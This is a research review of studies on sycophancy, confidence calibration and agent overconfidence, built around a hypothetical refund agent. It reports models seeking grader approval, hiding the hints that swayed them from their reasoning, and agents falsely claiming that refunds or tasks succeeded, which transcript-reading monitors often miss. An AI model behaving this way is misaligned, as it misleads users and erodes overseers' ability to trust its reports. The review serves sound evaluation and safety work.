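The older explanation of sycophancy is that training rewards models for agreeing with users. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that both people and preference models sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user to a correct one. Developers train preference models to predict human ratings, then use the predictions as rewards when training language models.

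Shapira and colleagues tested whether models agree with a user because the user will see the answer. They told the models either that the user would see the answer and could respond, or that only a private grader would see it. The user's false belief moved the answers by a similar amount in both cases. To check that the models had not ignored what they were told, the researchers asked them who would receive the answer and gave them a separate choice whose best option depended on who that was.

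This is good evidence against flattery aimed at a particular reader, but much weaker evidence about the role of training. If a model learned from rewards for agreement to give users' claims too much weight, it could keep doing so whoever reads the answer. The instructions in both versions also stated that only correctness counted towards the score, which removed any explicit reward for agreement.

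A second line of research concerns whether models pursue the approval of whatever grades them in training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, studies this. Such behaviour is hard to detect because a model trying to satisfy its grader and a model trying to help its user behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the user wants.

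Changing a model's beliefs about what its grader prefers isn't enough to show whether it is deferring to the grader or has changed its mind for a good reason. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gives the example of two ways to write a loop in Python. If a model learns that its grader prefers one and starts using it, it may be trying to please the grader, but it may also have inferred that users prefer it. The researchers therefore trained the model on synthetic documents stating that the grader wants one thing and users or developers want another, then measured whose preference it followed.

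They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Later versions sided more often with the grader. Reinforcement learning therefore taught the model to pursue approval, at least in this run.

The result is compatible with the private-grader test. The grader in that test wanted correct answers in both versions, so a preference for pleasing graders would not have led a model to treat the versions differently. Højmark and colleagues measured a preference for the grader's wishes, which differs from believing a user's false claim. Researchers could use their method to test the approval account directly, by teaching one model that graders reward agreement while users want the truth, and another the reverse.

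For the refund agent, the distinction affects which remedy will work. Hiding the customer's identity or telling the agent that the customer won't see its reasoning would help reduce flattery. If the agent is instead giving the customer's claim too much weight, it needs better information about how reliable such claims are.

### Giving way and not knowing

A model may also change its answer because it had little idea of the right one. Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, separate this from giving up a right answer. They asked three models multiple-choice questions in six languages, then challenged each answer with a remark such as "That is incorrect. Please reconsider your answer." The remarks never named an alternative. On general knowledge questions, averaged over languages and kinds of challenge, the responses fell into these groups:

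| Model | Right, kept | Right, changed | Wrong, kept | Wrong, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18% | 32% | 8% | 42% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 28% | 11% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 61% | 19% | 6% | 14% |

Llama changed its answer in about 74% of cases, but more than half of the answers it changed had been wrong. Across the three models, 40% to 45% of the changes from wrong answers ended on the right answer, and Pokharel and Agrawal compare the challenge to a coin flip. The models did somewhat better than guessing, since on a question with four options, a random switch to one of the other three would be right a third of the time.

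Knowing more didn't reliably make a model less likely to give up right answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Qwen gave up 64% of its right answers in English, its most accurate language, and 10% of those in Japanese, its least accurate.

However, a single right answer is weak evidence that a model knows something. Llama was right about half the time on the general knowledge questions. It would have had the same score if it had known a third of the answers and guessed among four options on the rest, and a third of its right answers would then have been lucky guesses. Giving up a lucky guess when somebody objects is reasonable. Sorting the answers by the model's initial confidence, or by its agreement over several samples, would separate knowledge from guesses better than sorting them by whether they were right.

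Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the share of right answers they abandoned by 13 to 33 percentage points. Telling them to put accuracy before agreement had less predictable effects, from a drop of 26 points to a rise of 4. But both approaches also made the models less likely to abandon wrong answers, including some they would otherwise have corrected. So the trade-off that Shapira and colleagues describe may apply here too.

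### What the user's view does to confidence

*AssertBench* (Lee and Chowdhary, 2025) measured how calibration changes with what the user claims. It used 2,000 true statements. The user said that a statement was correct, that it was incorrect, or that they didn't know. Seven Anthropic and OpenAI models then agreed or disagreed and gave their confidence as a percentage. In all seven, calibration error was lowest when the user said the statement was correct and highest when the user said it was incorrect. The difference was about 15 points for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 68 for o3-mini.

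Every statement in the test was true, so a model that always agrees with the user is right 100% of the time when the user affirms and 0% when the user denies. If its confidence stays at 90%, its calibration error is 10 points in the first case and 90 in the second. The difference therefore doesn't show that agreement makes models better judges of their own answers. The test mostly shows that o3-mini's confidence did not fall when its answers got worse. Adding an equal number of false statements would remove the built-in advantage of agreeing.

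The confidence that models gave when the user took no side is more informative, because in most of them low confidence gives some warning that an answer will depend on what the user thinks. o3-mini averaged about 89% confidence on statements where it later kept the same view whatever the user said, against 71% where the user's view changed its answer. Of the other six models, all but GPT-4o-mini were also more confident on statements where they kept their view, although for Claude 3.5 Sonnet the difference was only 81% against 78%.

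Users also meet confidence in ordinary prose, without a percentage. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, had two other models read each prompt and reply and estimate the probability that each one expressed for a factual claim. They removed prompts that contained new evidence. The score is the slope of the model's expressed belief against the user's, in log odds and multiplied by 100, so at 20 the model's belief moves a fifth as far as the user's. They scored conversations and instructions separately:

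| Model | Conversation | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 |

The second column matters more for agents, because people mostly give agents tasks. A doctor might write that a patient's symptoms clearly indicate no serious risk and ask for a report recommending discharge. A model that would question the claim in conversation may write the report without comment. All 18 models in the study scored higher on instructions, even though the study included only tasks where the truth of the claim clearly mattered. The size of the scores is less certain than the ranking, because one of the two judging models gave every model a higher instruction score than the other judge did, by 6 to 34 points.

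Botas and colleagues warn that a model with rigid beliefs could also score near zero. Claude Fable 5's score of 1 in conversation is therefore not enough evidence on its own. A developer also needs to know how far the model changes its judgement when the user gives a good reason.

### Whether the reasoning mentions the user

Reading a model's chain of thought may not reveal deference, because models often don't mention the hint that changed their answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor had indicated a certain answer. When the models switched to the hinted answer, their reasoning acknowledged using the hint in an average of 25% of cases for Claude and 39% for R1.

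Reasoning that never mentions the user is therefore poor evidence that the user had no influence. A mention of the user is not reliable evidence of influence either. Bhalla and Gligorić's method makes the model write down the user's suggestion every time, yet the suggestion has much less effect on the answer than it does without the method.

Comparing a model's answers with and without the user's opinion is more dependable than reading its explanations. The refund agent can decide each case once with the customer's opinion and once in a separate session without it, keeping facts such as the purchase date in both. If its confidence passes 90% only when the opinion is present, the shop can check the increase against its records of how often such customers are right. If the shop has no such records, a person should decide.

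## Whether agents can judge their own chances of success

A refund can take an agent many steps, such as reading the request, finding the order, checking the warranty terms, sending the payment and writing to the customer. The shop needs the probability that the whole task will succeed, and small errors in estimating each step's chances can compound into a large error. If each of 50 steps independently succeeds 98% of the time, the whole task succeeds 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36% of the time. An agent that estimates 99% for each step would expect the task to succeed 61% of the time.

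The steps of a real task aren't independent, because an agent can repair an earlier mistake or build on it. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) tested nine frontier models on software tasks that required them to keep building on their own code. The share of Claude Opus 5.5's runs that had passed every step so far averaged 54.7% in the first fifth of a task and 19.2% in the last fifth.

Multiplying an agent's confidence in each step is a poor way to estimate its confidence in the whole task. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) replaced these confidences with random numbers, and on several benchmarks the product still helped to detect failed runs. The product shrinks with every step, so it partly measures the length of the run, and an agent in trouble often takes more steps.

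The agent also gathers its own information, so an early mistake affects what it reads later. Once it has finished, its work is part of the context and can look like good evidence that the task succeeded. Models already rate an answer higher when it is presented as their own.

### Estimates before and after the work

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which agents change real software projects and tests check whether the changes work. The changes average 107 lines across four files. One agent wrote the proposed change, or patch, and a second agent running on the same model estimated the probability of success. When estimating before the work, the second agent could read the task and the project but couldn't run code. When estimating afterwards, it could see the patch and the changed project,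 but not the record of how the first agent had arrived at the patch.

| Model (actual success) | Estimate | Mean | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (35%) | Before the work | 70% | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| | After the work | 73% | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| | After looking for bugs | 61% | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | Before the work | 99% | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| | After the work | 77% | 0.51 | 0.66 |
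| | After looking for bugs | 62% | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | Before the work | 64% | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| | After the work | 61% | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| | After looking for bugs | 47% | 0.64 | 0.24 |

After attempting the tasks, all three models overestimated their success by 34 to 55 percentage points. They were also poor at distinguishing their successes from their failures. Across all the models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks put the chance of success at 70% or higher.

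In all three models, estimates made before the work were slightly better at ranking successes above failures than estimates made after it, although they used less information. Kaddour and colleagues state this without qualification in the conference abstract, but the evidence is weak. For GPT, the 95% interval for AUROC runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. The study, with 100 tasks and as few as 22 successes, is too small to establish that the earlier estimates are better, but it does show that seeing the finished patch gave reviewers no clear advantage.

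A possible reason is that a plausible patch draws attention away from what made the task hard. In one task, the agent had to add a dark-mode option to a web browser. Before the work, the estimated chance of success was 45%, because the agent might not know the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the software the browser is built on. After the work, the reviewer found the logic sound and raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

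Favouritism towards their own work doesn't explain the agents' overconfidence. On 25 tasks, GPT put the average chance of success at 74% for its own patches and 51% for Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher than its own. GPT's patches did succeed more often, and both models' ratings were far too high for both sets of patches.

### Doubt during the work

Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates when the coding agent was 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through a task. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% to 17% and GPT's from 67% to 47%, but confidence fell on successful tasks as well as failing ones. Claude's fell by 46 points on successes and 38 on failures, so stopping the runs with the steepest falls would have tended to stop successful ones. Gemini was a partial exception, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

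The growing doubt still improved GPT's calibration by moving its average estimate closer to its success rate. Three quarters of the way through, its ECE was 0.19, lower than for any of its estimates in the table, but its AUROC was 0.53, barely better than chance.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found the opposite trend in several models. They gave ten older models 499 software tasks and, after every tool call (running a command or reading a file), asked for the probability of success. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The wording may matter, since Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent about its own chances, whereas Kaddour and colleagues had an evaluator look for signs of confusion in the record.

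The Sonnet models' estimates were most useful in the early steps. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they later solved and more slowly on the others, so the gap in confidence between the two groups first widened and then closed. The models with reasoning switched on did no better than the rest.

### Looking for bugs

Kaddour and colleagues told some reviewers to look for problems in a patch instead of asking them whether it was correct. This lowered ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, and roughly doubled the cost of a review, from $0.23 to $0.52. One patch, which failed, added a missing identifier to a list of fields that a library website should fetch. The ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of being correct. The reviewer looking for bugs followed the data further, found that a later function would still leave the identifier out, and gave the patch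 a 25% chance.

ECE can improve because confidence falls on all patches or because it falls mainly on the failed ones. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points on successful patches and 12 on failed ones, so its reviewers became more pessimistic without getting better at spotting bad patches. Claude's fell by 8 points on successes and 16 on failures, and Gemini's by 5 and 18. Larger drops on failures are what better judgement would produce, and AUROC rose for both models, but the differences could be due to chance (p = 0.09 and 0.18).

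For GPT, Platt scaling of the ordinary reviews gave far better calibration than looking for bugs, with an ECE of 0.01. However, Kaddour and colleagues don't mention using separate tasks for fitting and testing. If they used the same 100 tasks for both, a tiny ECE is almost guaranteed. The fit makes average confidence equal to the success rate, and GPT's estimates contained so little information that the corrected values would all lie near 35%, far below a 90% threshold.

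### Agents that search and run code

In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect of tools on calibration depends on the tool. They tested Qwen2.5-3B without tools, with tools, and after training to use them. On questions it got wrong in all three conditions, training with web search raised its confidence from 88% to 95% on one set of factual questions, and training with a tool that runs code lowered its confidence from 97% to 89% on a set of mathematics problems. A search nearly always returns something that looks relevant, so it rarely gives the clear warning that a program does when it crashes or returns an impossible number.

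With search, accuracy on all the factual questions rose from 15.5% to 43.1%, so the result is less bad than it sounds. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so overconfidence was at most 57 points with search, compared with probably about 70 without it. Search therefore seems to have reduced overconfidence overall while making the remaining mistakes harder to notice. With code, both changes were good, as accuracy rose from 63.4% to 77.0%.

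Larger search agents can tell their successful runs from their failed ones well once they have finished. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open models, the largest with a trillion parameters, answer questions that require long web searches or expert knowledge, and state their confidence at every step. The average AUROC was 0.85 at the end but at most 0.60 halfway through, when agents were often rating a line of search they later abandoned. Their final confidence was still much too high, averaging 65% when only 31% of the runs succeeded.

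An AUROC of 0.85 is far above the 0.51 to 0.58 that Kaddour and colleagues found for judgements made after the work. The type of task can't be the whole explanation, because three of the models that Li and colleagues tested also reached 0.79 to 0.87 on command-line tasks. A more likely cause is that Li and colleagues' agents could see the record of their own work, including searches that had found nothing, while the patch reviewers saw only the result. But the evaluators who judged half-finished patches had the record and still discriminated poorly, so differences between the tasks and models probably matter too.

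Li and colleagues also compared two ways of using an agent's confidence. They either interrupted the agent whenever its confidence dropped, or restarted runs that ended with low confidence and told the agent that its previous answer was probably wrong. Restarting gave higher accuracy for the same number of steps.

An agent can also achieve a high AUROC by recognising which tasks are hard, even if it cannot tell how its current attempt is going. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) separates these abilities by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task. After training on the final outcomes of its runs, a 7-billion-parameter agent could tell from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but had much more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one. The shop can use the first ability to pass difficult requests to a person, but it needs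 the second to decide whether to retry a request.

A model's internal state may contain some information about its chances of success that its token probabilities don't capture. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026), a classifier that read the internal state of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B predicted success on database tasks with an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.70 for token probability. Only developers who run the model themselves can use this method.

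### When the agent reports that it has finished

Many agents never estimate their chance of success and just report that the job is done. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 customer-service runs by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In a typical false report, the agent tells a customer that a refund has gone through when the database has no record of it. On retail tasks, 47% of failed runs ended with a false claim of success. If every successful run also ended with a claim of success, about 12% of the success claims on these tasks were false.

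On telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result, only 3% of the failures ended in a false claim. The tasks differed in other ways too, so the checking may not be the only reason for the low rate.

Having a second model read the transcript is a weak safeguard against an agent's false claims of success. Five models, tested with several prompts, never exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 at telling false claims from real successes, because confident closing messages misled them. A simple classifier based on word counts reached 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training. If an agent claims to have issued a refund, though, the shop can check its payment records.

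A reviewing agent has less evidence to judge from when no such record exists, as in data analysis. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) had a supervising agent estimate how often a repeated analysis would give a more positive conclusion. The correlation between its estimates and the actual frequencies was 0.34 when the data contained a real effect and 0.18 when they contained none.

### What newer models do

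The most recent test, *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ran eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 100 tasks in simulated homes, such as cleaning a stain with a mop and then sitting down. The simulator sometimes made an action fail without an error message, for example by making the agent drop the mop. The models stated which parts of the task they expected to complete, or had completed, and how confident they were that their answer was exactly right.

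All eight models judged their success more accurately after the task than before it, but they still overestimated how much they had done, with an ECE between 0.09 and 0.35. They also often reported progress when nothing useful had happened. In one run, the agent dropped a piece of bread and then, because its hand was empty, reported with 88% confidence that it had eaten the bread. False reports of progress also raised confidence in the final outcome, though less than true reports did.

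In this study, judging success after the task instead of before it didn't generally hurt discrimination. AUROC rose from 0.77 before the task to 0.82 after it for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 0.74 to 0.86 for GPT-6.1 Terra, but fell from 0.87 to 0.81 for GPT-6 Luna. This isn't a direct retest of Kaddour and colleagues' result, because a model that correctly reports its own failure is scored as correct here.

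Yang and colleagues did use different tasks to fit and test their recalibration of the confidences, and ECE fell for every model and every type of judgement. It fell to 0.0003 for Gemini 3.8 Flash's judgements of single steps, because all the corrected confidences were in the same group and close to the average accuracy. The same may have happened with GPT's patch reviews.

Newer agents aren't always overconfident. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked agents to rebuild programs from scratch and then predict their own scores on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by 20 points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol also overestimated its scores, in several cases predicting one in the mid-90s when the real score was below 50%. Claude Opus 5 mostly underestimated its scores, typically by more than 10 points. It also scored much higher than Sol (96.8% against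 82.0%), so the difference in their predictions may be another example of the hard-easy effect. A predicted score isn't a probability of success, so these errors can't be compared directly with the overconfidence in the patch reviews.

None of these newer studies repeats the comparison between ordinary review and looking for bugs. The evidence for looking for bugs comes from GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Stronger models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra may find more of the bugs or need less prompting to look for them. The finding that estimates made before the work separate successes from failures slightly better also needs a larger test on software tasks with current models.

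### Whether agents act on their confidence

Even a well-calibrated agent is unsafe if it ignores its confidence when deciding what to do. Barkan and colleagues tested whether models act on their confidence by offering them nine programming jobs in a row, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. The models could solve half of the jobs, so accepting all nine would earn nothing on average. Their decisions were roughly rational given the confidence they stated, but they accepted too many jobs because that confidence was too high. After some failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept about half of the jobs, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed.

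Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found a more worrying result with single questions. They scored answers as the refund shop does, but with penalties for wrong answers ranging from 0.1 to 100 points. With a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% confident. The models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, answered almost every question, whatever the penalty. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

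The two studies agree where their conditions overlap. In Barkan and colleagues' study, the penalty equalled the reward, so any job with more than a 50% chance of success was worth taking. An overconfident model can therefore accept nearly every job and still act consistently with its confidence. Wang and colleagues also found that decisions mostly matched stated confidence for penalties up to 5. The match broke down at penalties of 10 and above, and the refund shop's penalty of nine is close to that range.

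Stated confidence is still related to what a model does. Kumaran changed Gemma 4's internal state along a direction tied to its stated confidence, and this changed how often the model abstained. The difficulty seems to be in adjusting the decision to how serious a mistake would be.

A program can compare a model's stated confidence with the threshold for answering. When Wang and colleagues did this with the correct threshold, scores on Humanity's Last Exam improved for all ten models at penalties of 10 or more. GPT-5-mini's average rose from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. But all ten averages were still negative, and a model that answered nothing would have scored 0. The refund shop should therefore have a program make the comparison, and check on past requests that this earns more than sending every case to a person.

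## How to correct confidence, and where corrections stop working

If a program compares an agent's confidence with a 90% threshold, the agent should be right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. Recalibration is the easiest way to achieve this, because it requires only a record of past cases and a formula such as Platt scaling.

If an agent reports 95% confidence on each of 100 requests and gets 78 right, recalibration lowers every score to 78%. If that is too low for the agent to act, it acts on none of them. Recalibration can't separate the 78 correct decisions from the 22 wrong ones, because it gives requests with the same original score the same new score.

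A second agent is also right 78 times with an average confidence of 95%, but its confidence varies. It gives 97% on 50 requests, of which 47 are right, and 93% on the other 50, of which 31 are right. Platt scaling changes these levels to 94% and 62%. The agent now acts only on the first 50 and, at the shop's penalty of nine, earns 47 − 9 × 3 = 20 points instead of losing 120. Its original confidence was already higher on the group it got right more often, and the correction lets a fixed threshold separate the two groups.

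Shen (2026) proves in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* that a correction cannot change AUROC if it keeps answers in the same order of confidence. The answers above any threshold after such a correction are the same ones that were above some threshold before it, so the available trade-offs between handling more cases and making fewer mistakes also stay the same. One of the models Shen tested, Gemma3-12B, answered 89.2% of a set of school science questions correctly, with an AUROC of 0.509. No such correction can make its confidence useful for finding the 10.8% it got wrong.

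Temperature scaling also cannot lower a confidence from above 50% to below it, because dividing a positive logit by any temperature leaves it positive. Qwen2.5-0.5B was right on only 22.4% of TruthfulQA's misconception questions, and the best temperature left its ECE at 0.283. Platt scaling, which can also shift the logit, reduced the ECE to 0.060.

### A correction fitted on one task and used on another

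The right correction for a model depends on the task. For Qwen2.5-7B, Shen's best scaling temperature was 0.97 on the science questions and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. A temperature of 0.97 leaves a stated confidence of 95% almost unchanged, while 8.94 lowers it to 58%.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested such transfers systematically with model judges, which mark other models' answers. Their eight tasks included mathematics, reading, summarising and writing code, with 40 answers each. A judge saw the question, a reference answer and the answer to be marked, and gave a probability that the answer was right. The researchers fitted a correction on 24 answers from one task and applied it to 24 answers from another. They also tried fitting it on 16 separate answers from the new task. With 13 judges and two models writing the answers, this made 1,176 transfers. These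 are the results for the main 448, from eight small judges:

| Correction | Change in Brier score | Transfers it made worse |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling from one other task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling from one other task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling from all seven other tasks | −0.163 | 17% |
| Platt scaling from 16 answers on the new task | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling from 16 answers on the new task | −0.171 | 9% |

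The gains look large because the judges started from a poor average Brier score of 0.414. The best correction reached about 0.243, only slightly better than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. So much of the improvement probably came from making wrong judgements less extreme.

This may also explain why temperature scaling transferred more safely. A high temperature only pulls confidence towards 50%, whereas Platt scaling also carries over how often answers were right on the first task. In a fifth of the Platt fits, the slope was close to zero, so the correction gave nearly every answer the same confidence regardless of the judge's original confidence. If 90% of answers were right on the first task and 30% on the second, such a correction would still assign about 90% confidence to answers on the second.

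Better judges had less to gain from a correction fitted on another task. For four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Platt scaling fitted this way gave worse results in 55% of transfers. It also worsened the Brier score of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only frontier judge, raising it by 0.052 on average. Fitting on 16 answers from the new task instead lowered the score by the same amount.

Afrin and Shihab show that a correction can fail on a new task even if the model's answers are right about as often as on the old one. Suppose a judge gives half of the answers a confidence of 25% and the other half 75%. On the first task, these answers are right 25% and 75% of the time, so the judge is perfectly calibrated. On the second, the answers given 25% are right 75% of the time, and those given 75% are right 25% of the time. Half of all answers are right on both tasks, but on the second the judge's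 confidence is off by 50 points at both confidence levels.

In the experiment, the difference in accuracy between tasks had a correlation of only 0.25 with the change in Brier score from Platt scaling, and the 95% interval included zero. The correlation fell to 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers. The judge's uncorrected Brier score on the 16 new answers was a better warning sign. Each transfer used few answers, so the averages are more reliable than any single result. Still, the averages support labelling a few cases from the new task and fitting the correction on those.

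### When the prompt changes

Adding a document or an opinion to the prompt can have the same effect as changing the task, because the model may state the same confidence while being right much more or much less often. When Liu and colleagues added contradicting passages, accuracy fell sharply but average confidence barely changed.

Suppose the shop uses requests without documents or opinions to fit a correction that turns 95% into 78%. When the prompt includes the right warranty page, the agent still states 95% and is right 96% of the time, so the corrected figure is 18 points too low. When the prompt includes a mistaken remark from the customer, the agent still states 95% but is right only 60% of the time, so the corrected figure is 18 points too high. The shop could fit a separate correction for each kind of prompt, or add a term to Platt scaling that applies only when the customer has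 given an opinion. Either would correct the average for that kind of prompt, but would adjust the same stated confidence by the same amount whether the customer is right or mistaken.

Few studies seem to test directly whether a correction still works after conditions change. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) comes close. It sets confidence thresholds meant to keep errors below a limit, and reports that recalibration could restore this guarantee after a change of prompt. With a standard threshold, even a moderate change in the mix of easy and hard questions pushed errors above the limit in up to 47% of trials. Afrin and Shihab also reworded their judges' prompt, but they seem to have fitted a new correction for each wording, which doesn't test whether an old correction still works.

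For opinions, Botas and colleagues cite a 2024 paper on a closely related problem, *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*. The main evidence for refitting after adding a document or an opinion is still the transfer results and how much these additions change accuracy.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Training can change how a model forms its confidence, which a formula applied afterwards can't do. *Beyond Binary Rewards* uses this reward in reinforcement learning, where c is the confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

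reward = y − (c − y)²

At 90% confidence, the model earns 0.99 for a right answer and loses 0.81 for a wrong one. As with the Brier score, it earns the most on average by stating its actual chance of being right, p. Its expected reward is then p², so it also earns more by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Not every scoring rule has this second property. With a logarithmic penalty instead of a squared one, an answer that has a 50% chance of being right and is given with 50% confidence has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. A wrong answer given with 0% confidence gets a reward of 0, so the model would do better by being wrong on purpose.

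*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) shows that the reward in the squared version is twice an agent's score averaged over all thresholds t from 0 to 1, where a right action earns 1 − t points and a wrong one loses t. The refund shop's payoff ratio of one to nine corresponds to t = 0.9, and the reward gives that threshold no more weight than any other.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions with Wikipedia paragraphs, after removing none, one or both of the relevant ones. ECE was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary training for right answers. AUROC was 0.69 instead of 0.50, and accuracy was about a point lower. On six other sets of questions, ECE was 0.21 instead of 0.46, much better but still poor. Prompting the model with ordinary training to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE on the training task only to 0.34.

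The same paper also tested a second model trained to predict whether the first was right. On the training task, it was nearly as well calibrated as the reward-trained model (an ECE of 0.07), but it did less well on the other questions (0.24). In a separate experiment on mathematics, the second model was better than the reward-trained one at telling right answers from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67). Using a second model is therefore a serious alternative to reward training if the agent's task won't change.

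In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) later found a weakness in this kind of training. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only the outputs a model produces during training. A model that almost always states 95% confidence rarely states 40%, so it rarely receives the higher reward that 40% would bring on a hard question. After they trained Qwen3-8B with the reward from *Beyond Binary Rewards*, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

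Wang and colleagues write that AUROC did not rise during this training, but in their final mathematics tests it was 0.72 for the original model and 0.82 for the trained one. The narrow range of confidence therefore limited the gain but did not prevent it.

Their remedy is to teach the model to use a wider range of confidence levels before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each question and set each answer's confidence target halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's own score, which is 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, the right answers get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%. They fine-tune the model on equal numbers of answers at each target, then apply the same reinforcement learning. This lowered ECE on mathematics from 0.14 to 0.09 and on other subjects from 0.31 to 0.18.

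All of this requires access to the model's weights. So do CALIBER, which sets separate targets for confidence before and after reasoning, and NOVA, which trains the model to judge passages. Developers who use a leading company's model without access to its weights need another approach.

### Probes and groups of judges

A probe is a small formula that estimates confidence from a model's internal activity. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) fitted a linear probe to a judge's internal state at the last token of its output to predict whether the verdict was right, using the Brier score as the loss. The judge needs no further training. Running a probe takes about a tenth of the compute needed to draw ten samples, but fitting it requires labelled verdicts, which in this study came from a collection of about 23,000 comparisons.

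On JudgeBench, a hard set of comparisons that was not in the probes' training data, the probes had a lower ECE than stated confidence or repeated sampling for all six main judges. With Llama 70B, the probe's ECE was 0.077, compared with 0.145 for stated confidence. On the easier RewardBench, stated confidence did better than the probes for all six. The probes were too cautious there, while the judges' usual high confidence happened to match their high accuracy. Probes can therefore have the same problem as fitted formulas when applied to new data.

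*Beyond Binary Rewards* reported much weaker results with a probe, whose AUROC was 0.55 on the training task and 0.53 elsewhere. That probe was trained on a single kind of question, whereas Radharapu and colleagues used varied tasks and had the judges express their uncertainty before the verdict, which may have made that uncertainty easier to detect.

Combining several judges needs no access to their internals. Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared simple votes with a method in which one more model reads the judges' verdicts, confidence and explanations, and then decides. On 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, they got these results:

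| Method | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Best single judge (Qwen3-235B) | 77.4% | 0.118 |
| Majority vote | 80.0% | 0.108 |
| Qwen3-235B combines the judgements | 86.3% | 0.064 |
| DeepSeek-R1 combines the judgements | 68.6% | 0.214 |
| GPT-4o combines the judgements | 49.7% | 0.441 |

Qwen overruled the majority correctly 34 times and wrongly 12 times, while GPT-4o did so correctly 6 times and wrongly 112 times. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 were both worse calibrated when combining verdicts than when judging alone. The best of the 12 combining models also looks better than it would on new cases, because Tian and colleagues compared them all on the same 350 pairs. Anyone who uses this method pays for every judge on every request, and the majority vote is the better choice unless the combining model beats it on new cases.

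### Whether training for agreement damages calibration

Training that makes a model sycophantic might also damage its calibration. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tested this by training Qwen3-8B with a reward for agreeing with planted wrong answers and for sounding certain. On 1,000 general knowledge questions, the trained model's ECE was 0.103, compared with 0.097 for the original model. If the training had no effect on ECE, a difference at least this large would still occur about 38% of the time (p = 0.38), so the experiment doesn't establish that calibration collapsed, as the title claims.

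It doesn't rule out damage either. The 95% interval for each ECE was about 0.05 wide, which could hide an effect of a few points. Qwen already tended to correct planted mistakes, so the training may have changed it little. The test questions also contained no user opinions, so they could show whether sycophantic training harms calibration in general, but not what happens when a user is wrong.

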